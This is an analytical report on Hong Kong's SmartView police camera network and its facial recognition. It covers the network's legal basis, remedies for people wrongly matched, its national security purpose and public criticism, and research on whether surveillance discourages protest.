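SmartView could fail for lack of a clear legal basis before a court reaches the four steps. People should be able to find out roughly when the police may use a power against them, but the SmartView guidelines are internal. The government could point to a 2020 Court of Appeal ruling that let police search an arrested person's phone without a warrant in some urgent cases, although the statute did not mention the contents of phones. But the judges set conditions, including a written record of the search. A court might likewise accept a general power as the basis for SmartView, but only with firm safeguards.

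#### A live alert for a missing person

Suppose a woman in her eighties with dementia leaves a care home, and the police put her photograph on a watchlist for cameras nearby. Saving her life is a legitimate aim, and the successful search in the October trial suggests that an alert can help achieve it. Officers could watch the footage themselves, but this would take longer, and a delay of a few hours could endanger her.

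The best argument against the alert is that the software checks thousands of people to find one. The burden on those people is very small if the system deletes their face templates immediately, but greater if it keeps them.

Consent is a weaker justification than the police suggest. Relatives can agree to the use of a photograph, but they cannot consent on behalf of passers-by, or of a capable adult who has left home deliberately, perhaps to escape a violent partner. Police should check whether a missing person left deliberately before telling the family where that person is.

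An alert that covers only nearby cameras and ends when officers find the woman would very probably pass the test. A standing citywide alert for every adult reported missing would be harder to defend.

#### Keeping face data for 180 days

Detecting crime is also a legitimate aim, and old data can help with it. The government's best argument is that nobody can know in advance whose movements will matter, and later approval cannot recover facial data that the system has deleted. The lack of names and the approval rule reduce the burden on individuals. The third step requires the police to stay within what is reasonably necessary, which need not be the least intrusive option imaginable.

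However, the police could keep only the results of approved searches, shorten the retention period, or limit later searches to serious crimes. They have not published evidence that 180 days works better than 60. The burden would also fall mostly on people who are not suspected of anything, and they could escape it only by avoiding the cameras.

Whether the storage is lawful depends largely on whose faces the system keeps. If it holds only search results, the storage probably passes the test, although the police would still have to explain the retention period. If it keeps templates of everyone the cameras record, the third and fourth steps become serious obstacles, because the government would have to justify a searchable record of innocent people's movements. On the public evidence, that justification is weak.

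### What could a wrongly matched person do?

If the software mistakes a shopper for a robbery suspect and officers stop her, she can ask the police whether they hold data about her and request a copy. Under the Privacy Ordinance, the police normally have 40 days to answer and may charge a fee that is not excessive.

The footage may be gone by then, because the police delete it after about a month. The Ordinance lets the copy reflect any processing, including deletion, that would have happened regardless of the request, so the police could apparently delete the footage on schedule while her request was pending. She should ask quickly, give the exact time and place, and ask them in writing to preserve the footage.

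The police can refuse to give someone a copy of their data if doing so would be likely to hinder an investigation. They can also refuse to confirm that the data exists if confirming it would do the same harm. They must record the reasons for any refusal in a log, keep it for four years and let the Privacy Commissioner inspect it. Anyone who gets a copy and finds an error can ask for a correction.

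She can also complain to the Commissioner. A tourist can too, if they were in Hong Kong at the time. The Commissioner must normally investigate, but can refuse complaints that are trivial or about something the complainant has known of for more than two years. She can appeal against a refusal to the Administrative Appeals Board. The Commissioner can summon witnesses, enter premises and order an organisation to put a breach right. Ignoring such an order is an offence punishable by up to two years in prison.

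She would have to sue in the District Court for compensation, which can cover injury to feelings. The Commissioner can help with legal advice or a lawyer. But a false match does not prove a breach, because the law requires only practicable steps towards accuracy. The police could defend themselves by showing they took reasonable care, for instance by having an officer review the match. Her case would be stronger if they had set a very low threshold for a match or kept using the match after she showed her identity card.

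If officers arrested her, she could also sue for false imprisonment, and the court would have to decide whether the match gave them reasonable grounds for suspicion. She could separately ask a court to rule that the police had breached the Bill of Rights.

*A Guide on Application for Examination* describes how people who suspect covert surveillance can ask the surveillance commissioner to examine their case. A shopper picked out by cameras probably cannot use this procedure if the cameras were in a public place.

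## Why do the police list national security as a purpose?

When the police began putting up cameras in 2024, they did not list national security as a purpose. A leaflet from that year, the Hong Kong Police Force's *Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Televisions ("CCTVs") Installation Scheme*, lists three purposes: preventing crime, detecting crime, and preserving public order and safety. Raymond Siu, then police commissioner, also described the aim as fighting crime and keeping residents safe, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong police chief Raymond Siu backs government plan*.

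By June 2026 the Hong Kong Police Force listed four purposes on its SmartView page, with "Safeguarding National Security" first. It kept the wording of the other three. It briefly explains how cameras help with each of those three, such as by deterring street crime or giving investigators leads, but gives no explanation for national security.

### When and why the list changed

The old leaflet was still online on 21 September 2025. NDTV's *Hong Kong To Have 60,000 Surveillance Cameras With AI Facial Recognition* (2025), an Agence France-Presse story from 3 October, reported that the police said they needed SmartView to safeguard national security as well as to fight crime. The police were giving the new reason by then, but they may have started earlier, because the leaflet's figure of 2,000 cameras shows it was already out of date.

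Officials did not use the new reason consistently. In February 2026 Chris Tang, the Secretary for Security, told legislators that the system was crucial for both Hong Kong and national security, RTHK reported. But the paper his bureau wrote for the same Legislative Council meeting mentions national security only in the paragraph on choosing suppliers. The parts on why the police need more cameras and what the public would gain are about crime, police efficiency and crowds.

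The police do not seem to have said why they added national security as a purpose. The addition may be routine. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the government now treats national security as a standing principle of administration, and notes that even restaurant licences include national security clauses. Another reason could be the planned expansion to critical infrastructure. Listing the purpose also helps the police legally, because they need no privacy exemption to use data for a purpose they collected it for. The SmartView page gives no explanation, which best fits a routine addition, but this is a guess.

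### What the police said around the launch

In their statement of 18 November 2026, the police said they had designed the network to safeguard national security, maintain public order, protect lives and property, and prevent and investigate crime, Zhao reported. They were describing SmartView as a whole. In the reported statement, the police mentioned criminal investigations and missing people when discussing facial recognition itself, but gave no example of a national security case.

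The narrower list of uses from the 5 November briefing, crimes and high-risk missing people, covers national security offences without naming them, because they are crimes. It would include a search for someone suspected of sedition, for example.

Police Commissioner Joe Chow said on 14 November that facial recognition protected good citizens and monitored people who tried to commit crimes, Sing Tao reported. He did not mention national security in the remarks the paper carried.

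### What the two laws cover

Hong Kong has two main national security laws. Beijing imposed the National Security Law in June 2020, and Hong Kong's legislature passed the Safeguarding National Security Ordinance, often called Article 23, in March 2024. Some of the offences in these laws involve violence or spying, and others can be committed with words alone.

| Offence | Law | Connection with speech, assembly or foreign contact |
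|---|---|---|
| Secession | 2020 | Does not require force; inciting it can consist of words |
| Subversion | 2020 | Covers force and "other unlawful means"; inciting it can consist of words |
| Terrorist activities | 2020 | Mainly violence and sabotage, but also advocating terrorism |
| Collusion with foreign forces | 2020 | Can include asking a foreign government to impose sanctions |
| Treason and insurrection | 2024 | Mainly war and armed conflict |
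| Sedition | 2024 | Covers speech, publications and displays |
| State secrets and espionage | 2024 | Can cover publishing information or passing it abroad |
| Sabotage | 2024 | Mainly damage to public infrastructure |
| External interference | 2024 | Covers working with a foreign body to influence the government or elections by improper means |

The first trial under the 2020 national security law concerned violence as well as speech. Tong Ying-kit rode a motorcycle into three police officers at a demonstration while flying a flag with a protest slogan, and received a nine-year prison sentence for terrorist activities and inciting secession, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2021).

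Many later cases involved no violence. Courts sentenced 45 democrats to between four and ten years for subversion because they had tried to organise an unofficial primary election, according to Reuters' *Awaiting Justice*. In August 2026 a court convicted two former organisers of Hong Kong's annual vigil for the victims of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre of inciting subversion. The central issue was their group's slogan "end one-party dictatorship", according to a briefing that month by the campaign group Hong Kong Watch (2026). In the 2024 ordinance's first six months, courts jailed three people for sedition over a T-shirt, graffiti on buses and social media posts, according to Global Voices' *Hong Kong Article 23* (2024).

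What counts as a national security case is still changing. Eleven of the jailed democrats have permission to take their cases to the Court of Final Appeal, which will rule for the first time on what subversion requires. Human Rights Watch says that in June 2026 the government also gave the Chief Executive power to designate any criminal act a national security case. If so, an offence that has nothing to do with secession or spying could come under national security procedures, which make bail much harder to get.

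### How many people the police have arrested

The first row below comes from figures Tang gave in 2023, reported in The Standard's *Only 71 people convicted under national security law in three years*. The second is from a June 2025 interview with him, reported in The Standard's *Facial recognition coming to Hong Kong streets as police expand surveillance network*. China's Ministry of State Security published the third, according to 香港中通社's *香港國安法公佈實施6年以來394人涉危害國安被捕* (2026). The last is from the Hong Kong government, as quoted by Human Rights Watch.

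| Total since mid-2020, as of | Arrested | Prosecuted | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 250 | 151 | 71 |
| June 2025 | About 330 | 189 | 165 |
| April 2026 | 394 | 208 | 180 |
| June 2026 | 401 | Not given | 182 |

The 401 arrests in six years amount to roughly one for every 19,000 of the city's about 7.5 million residents. The police say SmartView helped them make about seven times as many arrests in two and a half years, so national security cases can account for only a small part of its use.

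Nearly half of the people arrested by April 2026 had not been prosecuted, though some of those arrests were recent. This matters for facial recognition because the police can search for a person's face long before a prosecutor decides whether there is a case.

### The official argument

The government's case starts with the protests of 2019. They began over a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China, and most of the early marches were peaceful. But in July protesters broke into the Legislative Council building, and in the following months some threw petrol bombs, wrecked railway stations and beat people who disagreed with them. A street cleaner died after a brick struck him during a clash. The police eventually arrested more than 10,000 people over the protests, according to Biometric Update.

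Many of the people who committed violence wore masks and disappeared into crowds or the railway. A linked camera network could help the police follow them there. This would also help victims on the other side, such as the passengers whom a mob attacked at Yuen Long station in July 2019. If officers can identify the few people who throw petrol bombs, they have less reason to arrest everyone nearby.

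Another part of the argument is the need to protect infrastructure. One person who damages a power supply or a railway signal can harm thousands of people, and the police would want to know quickly where that person had been and was going. It would be strange to let detectives use the software to find a burglar but not someone who had planted a bomb.

Officials also say the law threatens very few people. Tang said in 2023 that "ordinary citizens are most definitely not going to breach the law". The Ministry of State Security wrote that the laws target a tiny minority. It said security helps the city prosper and protects investors as well as residents.

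The argument is strong for violence and sabotage. But the events of 2019 do not explain why the police added national security to the list in 2025 and not in 2024, when the protests were more recent. The low arrest figures support the claim that few people are affected directly. But Tang's assurance also depends on ordinary people knowing what the law forbids, and a person may wear a T-shirt that breaks the law without thinking of it as a threat to the state.

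### What would face matching add?

Face matching can show where someone was, but not what they intended, and intention is often the main issue in a national security trial.

Facial recognition is most clearly useful after an attack. If someone left a bomb at a station, officers could take the person's face from one camera's footage and search footage from other cameras to trace their route to and from the scene. Preventing the attack is harder, because a saboteur nobody suspects would not be on the watchlist. The software would also have helped little in Tong's case, since he rode his motorcycle into police officers.

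Facial recognition would probably have added little to the largest subversion case either. That case produced 45 of the 68 subversion convictions that Reuters counted. The defendants included former lawmakers and other well-known politicians, and they had organised the primary openly. Camera records might show who attended a private meeting, but messages and documents would usually be better evidence of what they planned.

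In cases about online speech, the police first need to find out who controls an account, and they can't do that with street cameras. They could then use a live alert to find the suspect, though a home address would often be enough. Anyone leaving through the airport already has to show a travel document, so face matching adds less there than it would in a railway station.

In July 2026, a court convicted a teenager of sedition for anti-government graffiti in a mall toilet, according to Hong Kong Watch's July briefing (2026). In a similar case, a camera in the corridor would show everyone who went in during the relevant hours. Officers could then search other cameras for each person and follow them to a station or a housing estate. Before SmartView, this might have taken too many hours to be worth doing for graffiti, so facial recognition could make the biggest practical difference in some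 of the least serious cases.

Facial recognition could also make tip-offs more useful. The police's national security hotline had received nearly 920,000 messages by June 2025, according to The Standard. If someone sent a photograph of a stranger holding a banner, officers could try to find out where the stranger went next. The police have not said whether they may use photographs from the public for such searches.

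### Do national security searches follow the same rules?

Zhao's report of the approval and logging rules mentions no exception for national security. Read literally, the rules also cover national security searches, but only the unpublished police guideline could confirm this.

In national security cases, the rules made under Article 43 of the 2020 law already let the Chief Executive, instead of a judge, authorise the most intrusive covert surveillance. The police could also have a separate approval route for face searches in these cases, perhaps requiring an officer above the rank of inspector. That might be stricter within the force but no more independent of the government.

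It is also unclear whether anyone outside the police will learn how many national security searches the force makes. SmartView's published totals do not separate national security cases from other crimes. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2026), the government has refused to explain how it spends its HK$18 billion national security fund, citing Article 14 of the 2020 law. That article protects information about the work of the city's national security committee from disclosure. Human Rights Watch says the police increasingly do not announce national security arrests. Even if the force published a yearly count of face searches, it might leave out those made for national security.

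The police have a National Security Department, which the 2020 law required them to create. They have not said whether its officers belong to the small group trained to use facial recognition, have to ask that group to run searches, or have their own access. If the department has its own access, it might also keep its own logs, which the people who review ordinary searches might never see. Beijing also has a national security office in Hong Kong, and the police have not said whether they would share search results with it.

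## What did critics object to, and how did the authorities answer?

The November launch drew very little criticism from named people or groups. The day before, Police Commissioner Joe Chow said he understood the public's concern about privacy, Sing Tao Daily reported. Three days later, the police gave the Global Times a statement that Zhao described as a response to "public concerns about data security". Neither report identifies anyone who had raised these concerns. Agence France-Presse's launch story, carried by Noovo Info, quotes no opponent of SmartView and mentions only that China's large-scale use of AI surveillance worries international rights groups.

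### The critics

The most detailed criticism from a named person came more than a year before the launch. In October 2025, Eric Lai, a senior fellow at the Georgetown Center for Asian Law, told Agence France-Presse that no independent watchdog effectively oversees Hong Kong's police. He said the city also has no clear rules on how law enforcement may use AI, so he doubted that existing law could prevent abuse. He also questioned whether officials properly considered human rights when buying such technology, according to the Jamaica Observer's version of the story (2025).

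Closer to the launch, journalists asked the most pointed questions. On 18 October 2026 Zhou wrote in Guancha, which usually supports Beijing's position, that SmartView was crossing an important line by extending into private malls. Zhou thought three questions would soon matter more than the number of cameras: who can view the pictures live, what the system can identify automatically, and whether people know that a camera in front of them sends pictures to the police.

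After the 5 November briefing, the Hong Kong magazine Economic Digest (經濟一週) commented that the authorities had not disclosed details of the privacy protections, the permitted uses of the data or the oversight system, according to the Chinese version of the anoni.net digest. As reported, these critics wanted to know the limits on facial recognition and who would enforce them, and none called on the police to abandon it.

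The OECD's *Hong Kong Plans Deployment of AI-Powered Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions worries about mass surveillance. It is weak evidence of criticism because AI software wrote the summary, and the summary names no critic.

#### Why were there so few?

Fear is one likely reason. People in Hong Kong can now go to prison for speaking out, reporting the news or even laying flowers, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong Silences Remembrance of Police Abuses* (2026). In June, Human Rights Watch also wrote that Beijing had restructured the city's government to answer to the Communist Party's leaders rather than to residents.

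The organisations that would once have led the criticism have also gone. The Democratic Party, formerly the largest opposition party, voted to dissolve in December 2025, and no opposition party sits in the legislature.

But Human Rights Watch was describing the general climate, and there is no direct evidence that anyone kept quiet about SmartView because of it. Some residents may approve of the system and others may not care. The police also gave the public only eleven days between the briefing and the launch. The lack of criticism is therefore weak evidence of what residents think.

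### The supporters

Support is easier to find, though most of it comes from officials and pro-government institutions. Wen Wei Po, a pro-Beijing newspaper, opened its report on the launch with the number of cases SmartView had helped solve. It quoted Chow at length but no critics. In early 2026 the Legislative Council's security panel and Finance Committee backed the funding.

The legislature's approval is weak evidence of public support. Voters directly elect only 20 of its 90 members, and a government-appointed committee vets every candidate. Legislators' reported questions about the funding focused more on staff costs and outdated software than on privacy.

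Ordinary residents have good reasons to want the system. A shopkeeper may feel safer if the police can trace a robber quickly, and someone whose father has dementia may care much more about finding him than about a camera checking strangers' faces. But the main launch reports quote no residents, for or against.

No survey of Hong Kong public opinion on SmartView's facial recognition appears to have been published either. The police had said they would weigh public acceptance before the launch, yet Chow announced the start date without citing any measure of it.

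The closest thing to a measure of public opinion is Chow's impression, from February, that opposition to street cameras has faded. Even if he is right, someone who welcomes a camera outside a jewellery shop could still object to software that keeps face data for 180 days. A useful survey would have separate questions on missing-person alerts, searches for suspects and stored data. Respondents would also need to trust that their answers were anonymous, since some may hesitate to criticise the police to a telephone interviewer.

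### Objections to what the system already does

#### The police approve their own searches

Lai's main objection was that no independent body oversees the police. Officials have answered by describing the force's internal rules. In 2024 Chris Tang, the Secretary for Security, said there were strict requirements for viewing footage, according to The Standard's *Police CCTV cameras to have facial recognition, says security chief*. By November 2026 the police were promising trained operators, a supervisor's approval for each use, and logs.

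These rules are a good safeguard against one officer looking up a former partner, but they do little to address Lai's concern about the force as a whole. Senior officers who wanted an improper search would outrank both the inspector who approved it and the people who reviewed the log.

Lai's claim holds up fairly well if it means that outside oversight is weak, but some does exist. The Privacy Commissioner can investigate, and the Independent Police Complaints Council reviews the police's own investigations of complaints against officers. In 2019 a panel of foreign experts advising the council on the protests stepped aside after finding that the council lacked the powers and capacity for the job.

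The best argument against requiring outside approval for each search is that approval takes time, and a missing person may be in danger. But an independent inspector could examine a sample of searches afterwards without delaying any of them. Officials do not seem to have explained why they did not choose this kind of review.

The authorities have not answered Lai's point about procurement either. The government said it approached suppliers directly for reasons of security and compatibility, which do not address human rights. Because the supplier's name is not public, outsiders cannot check whether its other customers have misused the product.

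#### The public had little say

In October 2025, the Privacy Commissioner's office declined to say whether anyone had consulted it about expanding the cameras, the Jamaica Observer and Biometric Update reported. The police have since said that they consulted the office about the mall connections and their operating procedures, though consulting a regulator does not show that residents had a say.

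Officials promised to give residents notice so that the community could adapt, according to The Standard's *Facial recognition could come to HK's CCTV network*, and they kept this promise. The government also asked legislators for their views on SmartView in a Legislative Council paper, but the paper left out facial recognition.

The public had some notice of the technology, because Tang had said in July 2024 that it was coming. But the police do not appear to have published draft rules for comment, and they did not describe the 180-day limit until less than two weeks before the launch.

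Cheng reported in *Hong Kong aims to add facial recognition to public CCTVs this year* that legal issues were still holding up the launch in February. Residents do not know how the police settled those issues, and the police have not published the legal advice they received.

The authorities could have held a consultation without revealing anything useful to criminals. It could have covered how long the police should keep face data, whether malls should have to put up notices, and how senior the approving officer should be.

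#### The police keep the details secret

Sing Tao reported that Chow defended the secrecy by saying offenders might exploit the system's limits. That reason applies to technical details, but Economic Digest had complained that the rules on privacy, data use and oversight were not public, and publishing those rules would not help offenders avoid detection.

Zhou's three questions are a fair test of how much the police have disclosed since October:

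| Question | Answer by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who can call up the pictures live? | For face matching, a few trained officers with approval. The rules for simply watching a mall's live pictures are less clear. |
| What can the system identify automatically? | Faces and number plates. The police have not published a full list of functions. |
| Will people know that a camera feeds the police? | Near police cameras, yes. In connected malls, only if the owner chooses to tell them. |

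Chow's secrecy is also in some tension with his case for deterrence. According to Wen Wei Po, he told reporters he hoped that facial recognition would make would-be offenders think harder about the consequences of breaking the law. Publishing a success rate would help to deter them if the software works very well, but would weaken the effect if it often fails. Secrecy therefore clearly helps the police if the results are poor, but residents cannot tell whether they are.

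#### The software checks people who are suspected of nothing

This objection does not depend on anyone abusing the system, because every search covers passers-by.

Chow replied that facial recognition protects good citizens and monitors those who try to commit crimes. That is the result he hopes for, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the software can't tell the two groups apart in advance and has to check both.

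The limits the police place on each search are a better reply. If the system compares a passer-by's face with a photograph and deletes the template a moment later, the intrusion is small. It is like an officer at a station entrance glancing at each face while looking for a lost child. The comparison is imperfect because no officer could do this at a hundred stations all night, but most people would probably accept such a search in an emergency.

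The authorities' reply fails if the system keeps the face templates of passers-by for later searches. The police could settle much of the argument by stating whose face data the system keeps.

The police say their cameras film only public places, but according to the Chinese version of the digest, it was unclear from reports up to 8 November whether the same limit applies to mall cameras connected to SmartView. A mall's own security cameras may cover a staff entrance or the corridor to a clinic, so the footage the police receive depends on which cameras the owner connects.

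### Objections to what the system could do

#### The uses could keep growing

Critics of surveillance often warn of "function creep", in which an organisation introduces a system for one purpose and gradually uses it for others. In less than three years, SmartView has gained connected cameras, a national security purpose and face matching.

Zhou worried mainly about live pictures from malls being combined with face matching. No mall appears to have joined SmartView by late November, so this was still only a prospect.

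Officials have mostly defended the growth instead of promising to limit it. When legislators discussed applying AI to people in October 2025, Tang said "that is something we must do". In February, Chow pointed out that many places around the world use facial recognition with CCTV, RTHK reported. The rules in those places differ widely, so their example does not show which uses Hong Kong should allow.

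The authorities can fairly say that they announced the main steps and that the legislature funded the expansion. But their announcements soon stopped limiting what they did. In August 2019, protesters in Kowloon cut down a "smart" lamppost because they feared it could recognise faces. Officials replied that the lampposts had no facial recognition. This may well have been true at the time, but the police now mount SmartView cameras on smart lampposts, among other places.

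Within two weeks of the briefing, the police added finding children lost in large crowds to the list of uses for the new function. Few people would object to this addition, and a lost child may count as a high-risk missing person anyway, but the police can change the list whenever they choose. If an ordinance set out the permitted uses, the government would have to ask the legislature before adding another, and the public would at least hear about it.

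#### The police could use it against political opponents

The worry that police might use SmartView's facial recognition against political opponents comes from Hong Kong's political setting. There is no public evidence that they have done so. Agence France-Presse's launch story mentioned the 2019 protests and the two security laws that followed, but did not quote anyone accusing the police of planning to use it this way.

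One worry is that officers will break the rules to follow a journalist or activist who is not suspected of any crime. The approvals and logs that officials cite make this riskier for officers, especially if they act alone. These safeguards offer much less protection if the order comes from the top, for the same reason that internal rules do not satisfy Lai.

Even if officers follow the rules exactly, they can search for people suspected of crimes, which in Hong Kong include sedition and incitement to subversion. People can commit both with words alone. Human Rights Watch's example of the flowers shows how broadly this power could apply. If the police treated a bouquet left outside a station as part of an offence, an officer could ask to search for the person who left it, and nothing in the announced rules would clearly prevent this.

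Chow's assurance to "good citizens" does not address this concern, because a peaceful critic can also be a criminal suspect. Officials would probably reply that anyone suspected of breaking the law should expect the police to look for them. Officials and critics therefore disagree mainly about what the law should punish, and better logging cannot resolve that disagreement.

The rules for SmartView could still reduce the danger by limiting face searches to missing people and to offences that involve violence, theft or serious physical danger. The police have not announced such a limit, which would keep the software out of cases that rest only on what someone said or wrote.

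## Does surveillance of this kind discourage protest?

Many of Hong Kong's protesters in 2019 tried to hide their identities. One student put on a mask as soon as she left the train because she did not know what people would do with information about her, according to AP's *Hong Kong protesters wary of Chinese surveillance technology*. By October, CCTV cameras in stations and streets were often left smashed or covered in black paint after a night of protest, Fortune (2019) reported. The police had refused to release information about their use of facial recognition, which added to the suspicion.

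On 24 August 2019 protesters in Kwun Tong, a district of Kowloon, toppled one "smart" lamppost and damaged 19 others, according to CNN (2019). The city had put up 50 of a planned 400 to collect data on traffic, weather and pollution. One man at the march told Hong Kong Free Press (2019) that the lampposts were "just a trick" for spying on people. That night the Hong Kong government (2019) repeated that they had no facial recognition function. The South China Morning Post reported that officials had already put some functions on hold in July and promised not to send footage to third parties for facial recognition.

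The denial did not settle the matter, partly because the lampposts had visual analysis and tracking functions. Nicholas Yang, the technology secretary, said nobody had ever activated these functions, CNN reported. The activist Joshua Wong asked whether the government could promise never to add facial recognition.

### The ban on masks

On 4 October 2019 the government used an emergency law to ban face coverings at public gatherings, starting the next day. Many demonstrators ignored the ban, according to DW's *Hong Kong's top court upholds mask ban*.

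The Hong Kong Department of Justice's *Summary of Judgment* (2020) describes three court rulings on the mask ban. In November 2019 the Court of First Instance struck down most of the ban. In April 2020 the Court of Appeal restored it for unauthorised assemblies but not for lawful ones. On 21 December 2020 the Court of Final Appeal upheld it for both. The lower courts had also found the police power to remove masks by force unconstitutional, and the government did not appeal that finding to the Court of Final Appeal.

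The Court of Final Appeal reasoned that masks had an "emboldening effect" on violent and peaceful protesters alike. If so, losing anonymity would discourage some peaceful people too, as critics of surveillance fear. But the judges were deciding whether the mask ban was rationally connected to its aim, and did not measure how many people masks emboldened.

The masks and the broken lampposts are good evidence that protesters feared identification, since some risked prosecution to avoid it. They are much weaker evidence about whether cameras reduced turnout. Reporters interviewed people who had come out anyway, and nobody counted those who stayed at home.

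Protesters also had other reasons to cover their faces. Masks helped against tear gas, and police had arrested more than 2,000 people by October, according to Privacy International's *Facial recognition increases risk for Hong Kong street protesters*. A woman at an August rally told CNN that her employer would fire her if a photograph identified her, and the crowd there forced an elderly man to delete pictures he had taken. Stuart Hargreaves, a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told CNN that fear of the lampposts was a proxy for wider fears about civil liberties.

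### What happened in mainland China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether police purchases of facial recognition reduce unrest in China's prefectures, administrative areas usually covering a city and its surroundings. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. Among nearly three million government contracts, they identified 28,023 contracts between public security bodies and facial recognition companies, including one that required a system covering at least 30 million people.

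Simply comparing prefectures would be misleading because police buy more of this software after unrest, so the prefectures with the most software could have the most unrest even if the software worked. The study found that when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a figure varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter.

The researchers got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but which the police do not choose. A statistical procedure searched 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder and wind, for combinations that predicted local unrest, especially on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers then asked whether weather favourable to unrest led to less of it where the police already had more facial recognition. In simplified form, their model was:

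unrest = *a* × software + *b* × weather + *c* × (software × weather) + other factors

In the baseline estimate, *b* was 0.92 and *c* was −0.23, with all variables measured in standard deviations. When the weather became one standard deviation more favourable, unrest rose by 0.92 standard deviations in prefectures where the police had an average amount of software, and by 0.69, about a quarter less, where they had one standard deviation more.

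| What a prefecture had more of | Change in the effect of favourable weather on unrest |
|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | About 25% smaller |
| Police facial recognition together with cameras | About 62% smaller |
| Facial recognition in other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals | About 5% smaller, which could be chance |
| Police cameras alone | No effective suppression found |

The third row is a useful check because, if well-run or technologically ambitious governments simply had less unrest, software in schools and hospitals should have shown a similar effect. The researchers also found that past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' career incentives did not explain the result.

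The estimate is imprecise, however. With all the study's controls, the reduction is about 28 percent, but the standard error implies a range of roughly 2 to 54 percent. In average weather, extra software made almost no difference (*a* was −0.008), and prefectures with more software and cameras together had more unrest, perhaps because police buy both after trouble. The study is therefore better evidence that facial recognition reduces outbreaks when conditions favour them than that it reduces everyday unrest.

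Unlike the weather, purchases of facial recognition were not random, and a city that buys it may tighten control in other ways at the same time. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) reports that Han Zhang of Brown University examined 51,611 contracts and found that protests fell in Chinese cities that digitally monitored their own grid workers, the local staff who watch households and mediate disputes. If the same cities bought both systems, some of the apparent effect of facial recognition could come from more diligent staff.

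The data also have problems. A contract does not show how often the police used the software. Only about a quarter of the "unrest" events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as calls for a boycott. Censorship could hide some events, though the results were similar for protests, demands and threats.

#### Cameras with and without face matching

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, supports the distinction between cameras and face matching. It located cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from China and compared them with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense, but camera density alone had no reliable effect on a city's total. In the most heavily monitored spots, cameras reduced protest within 200 metres, though some protests may have moved a street or two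 away. The citywide result is a correlation, and here too the purchases of facial recognition were not random.

Research published by the Social Science Research Council found that both cameras and human surveillance agents reduced protests in China, but only having more agents made complaints less likely to turn into unrest. Agents, unlike cameras, can talk to an angry tenant or settle a dispute over unpaid wages.

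None of these results shows that fear kept people at home. Police can also prevent a protest by finding its organisers or stopping people on the way. In Moscow, surveillance did not deter Andrey Chernyshov from setting out for an anti-war protest, but the metro's facial recognition flagged him on the way and police held him for a few hours, according to Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*. This difference matters for Hong Kong because live alerts could help police stop people who are determined to protest, as well as discourage others from trying.

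### Does knowing about surveillance change what people do?

Experiments can separate the effect of fear from the effect of arrests, because researchers choose at random who is reminded of surveillance. But much of this research is about online monitoring, so it is only indirect evidence about street cameras.

Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, surveyed 539 students at two Chinese universities. The students all read about a university that had moved students into a worse dormitory without a refund and might punish those who protested. Some then read that the university monitored students digitally, some that it used informers, and the rest that it did not know who took part in protests.

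The main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading this. Compared with the promise of anonymity, digital monitoring lowered their willingness to join an online complaint by 0.28 points on a four-point scale, where the average was 2.3. It also lowered their estimate of how many others would join by 16 percentage points, from an average of 44 percent. Xu's analysis suggests that much of the drop in willingness came from expecting fewer others to join. Digital monitoring had almost no effect on willingness to complain in front of other students, and informers had no statistically clear effect on willingness to join the online complaint.

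The experiment probably overstates how much a new camera system would discourage protest, because few real protesters start out certain that nobody can identify them. Complaining online about housing is also very different from marching in the street.

Karpa's *Surveillance Silences the Informed* reports a larger experiment in Kazakhstan that found a smaller effect. The November 2023 experiment included 5,025 people, some of whom were reminded that the government could access their online activity. The reminder raised the share who declined to answer politically sensitive questions, including one on whether protest is justified, by 3.3 percentage points. The increase was about 6 points among people who followed foreign media and too small to distinguish from zero among everyone else. Telling people that encryption protected their answers made no measurable difference. If Hong Kong is similar,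 the people surveillance silences may be those who follow politics most closely, and police promises to keep data safe may do little to reassure them.

The effect also appears outside authoritarian countries. Eck, Hatz and colleagues (2021) found in *Evade and Deceive?* that people in Japan were substantially more likely to quit a survey after being reminded of the government's ability to monitor people, even though quitting meant losing their payment.

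Karpa's *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers told some American participants that a government facial recognition system could identify people at an unauthorised protest. But the researchers measured support for the system rather than willingness to protest, and someone who disliked the system might march anyway.

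The effects may also fade. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two pilot surveillance projects in China that happened to coincide with national surveys. People complied more with everyday rules at first, but less so as they got used to the monitoring and reassessed the risks. A survey in Hong Kong just after the November launch could therefore exaggerate the lasting effect.

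Some people protest despite surveillance. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026) reports interviews with Ugandan opponents of an oil pipeline, all of whom assumed that the authorities were watching them closely. One had changed phones three times, suspecting they were tapped. But the researchers interviewed people who had protested, so they could not find out how many others had given up.

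Surveillance can also change who turns up, which a headcount could fail to show. The 2026 oiip policy brief *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* reports that protests in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia continued but relied more on young people, while some of those with more to lose dropped out. Some of the research reviewed in *'Nothing to lose or a world to win'* (2025) found that repression can even bring more people out.

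### Why Hong Kong is a hard place to measure it

SmartView did not end Hong Kong's mass protests. They had "largely died down" by December 2020, according to JURIST's *Hong Kong top court rules banning of masks in public gatherings constitutional* (2020), and the first SmartView cameras went up more than three years later.

Several changes other than surveillance could explain why protests have not returned. Pandemic rules restricted gatherings from early 2020, and national security prosecutions have since made protest riskier. Many of the groups that once organised marches have closed, so even willing protesters may have nothing to join. Many residents have also emigrated, and they may have been more likely to protest than those who stayed.

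Hong Kong now has so few protests that even a large effect would be hard to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that the city would average four small protests a year without facial recognition, and that the software prevented one a year. A city that averages four will have three or fewer in about 43 percent of years by chance, so one year's count would be very weak evidence of an effect.

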